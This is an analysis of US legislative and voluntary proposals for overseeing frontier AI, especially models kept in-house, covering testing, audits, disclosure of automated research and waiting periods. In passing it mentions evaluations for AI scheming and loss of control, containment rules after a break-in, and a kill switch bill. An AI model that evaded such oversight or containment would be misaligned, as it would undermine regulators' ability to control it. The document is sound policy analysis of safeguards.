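Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy that includes evaluations for scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying without complying, and it defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer".

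Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could refuse to take part for years while using a powerful in-house system, and that only a whistleblower or a later release would expose it. As in Europe, officials already know who the leading developers are, so the lack of a sanction is the more serious flaw. The bill has weak enforcement, yet it lets the government collect the model weights themselves, which is the riskiest form of disclosure.

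The FRONTIER Act also defines deployment as giving a model to a third party, but that definition matters less because other duties in the bill extend beyond deployment. The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to "internally utilize" a model. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as reportable incidents even if nobody was hurt, which would close one of the worst gaps in the state laws.

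The bill's size test also suits in-house models well. To count as a large developer, a company needs only $50 million in revenue over three years, but it must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that kept its best model in-house and sold little might never reach California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, yet it could easily meet the federal test. However, officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to smaller training runs that had become dangerous.

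The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the three years, would also need an assessment by a licensed verification organisation. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, this assessment judges whether their safety practices are adequate, while the yearly audit for large developers checks only whether they follow their own framework.

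After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules would apply most directly to models under test. Another response, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*).

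These bills have little time left in this Congress, though sponsors can reintroduce them in the next one. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

#### The Massachusetts plan

The Massachusetts Senate passed its AI rules on 24 July as part of a $575 million economic development package (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules would require an independent evaluation of each large developer's frontier models at least every 120 days. *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), a 23 July amendment to the package, details how this would work.

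The evaluator would assess every type of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research. It would have access to the developer's most capable frontier models and to unredacted documents, and would publish its own report with limited redactions. The developer would also publish a risk report at least every 180 days. That report would have to cover any in-house model materially more capable than everything the company has released, and include enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

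In variant B, the public would therefore get a risk report and an outside evaluation of a model the company never releases. None of the enacted state laws requires either. The risk report could still omit an unfiltered in-house version of a released model if the company judged the difference in ability immaterial, but the evaluator could challenge that judgment. The amendment also has a grace period. If Massachusetts defines large developers as California does, the hypothetical company would qualify on 1 January 2027, but the evaluation duty would not apply until 30 June, five months after staff began using the model.

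The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that AI companies disagree over the plan's four-monthly evaluations. In *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, Ryan (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the plan the strongest and clearest AI legislation in the country, while OpenAI warns that reviews would delay models useful for cyber defence and wants states to follow Illinois. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and reassembling it.

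The comparison is fair about the evaluation's depth, but an evaluator can examine a model while it stays in service. The amendment doesn't require a company to delay a release until the evaluator finishes, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. OpenAI's point about conflicting state rules is stronger. Anthropic's support may also be less of a sacrifice than it looks, because it already publishes regular risk reports and its competitors would have to start.

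The plan may well fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The House version of the package has no such rules, and the two chambers have been negotiating a compromise since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the talks were still stuck on 3 December and that the bill will not carry over to the next session.

#### Disclosing how AI builds AI

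In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring developers to tell the federal government in confidence how far they have automated their own research. It also proposes federal safety standards that could be raised but never lowered. If the standards failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to halt a model's development, internal deployment or external use.

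The disclosures are meant to keep standards and reviews from falling behind as research speeds up. In October, the group's framework offered officials a closer look at AI's role in building new models while a White House task force was working out its relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. Disclosure is probably the best use of the research-share measure, because officials could learn from imprecise figures without tying any duty to an exact percentage.

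#### Amodei's waiting period

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to outline legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

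The waiting period directly targets internal deployment. If it began on 1 February, the hypothetical company could not use its model to work on a successor until between 2 April and 2 May. The wait would take up 28% to 42% of the in-house period in variant A. Staff could presumably still test the model and use it for other work, so someone would have to decide whether, for example, repairing the code that runs experiments counts as helping to build the next model. The plan also needs a definition of "much stronger", or companies could avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps.

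David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to protect themselves, usually from competitors. Anthropic had faced similar suspicion in October over a leaked draft bill (Gold, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, 2026).

The charge is partly plausible. A rich company can pay for evaluators more easily than a new one can, and if every developer has to wait, the leader keeps its lead. But high thresholds would exempt small companies, and the developers whose models speed up research most, probably including Anthropic, would lose the most by waiting. Whatever Amodei's motives, the rules should be judged on whether they reduce risk and whether newcomers could afford to comply. A wait is hard to justify on present evidence unless evaluators would use the time for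 tests that could change the decision.

#### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the ban depends on what a system can do, it would apply even to a model that was never released. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI.

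This proposal needs the most carefully drawn trigger, because an ability threshold set in the wrong place would make a useful product illegal. Under a reporting duty, the same mistake would produce an unnecessary report. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban might forbid the hypothetical company's main use of its model, depending on how much human direction the law required.

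#### The voluntary accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has no penalties but sets the nearest deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

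Neither deadline depends on releasing a model, so the auditors could examine internal use from the start. Whether they do will depend on the January standards, which come a month after the deadline for companies to hire the auditors. If the standards require auditors to see in-house models and the assessments behind confidential summaries, the accord could provide some of the outside checking that Illinois will not require until 2028. However, a company could still withdraw from the accord if it disliked the results.
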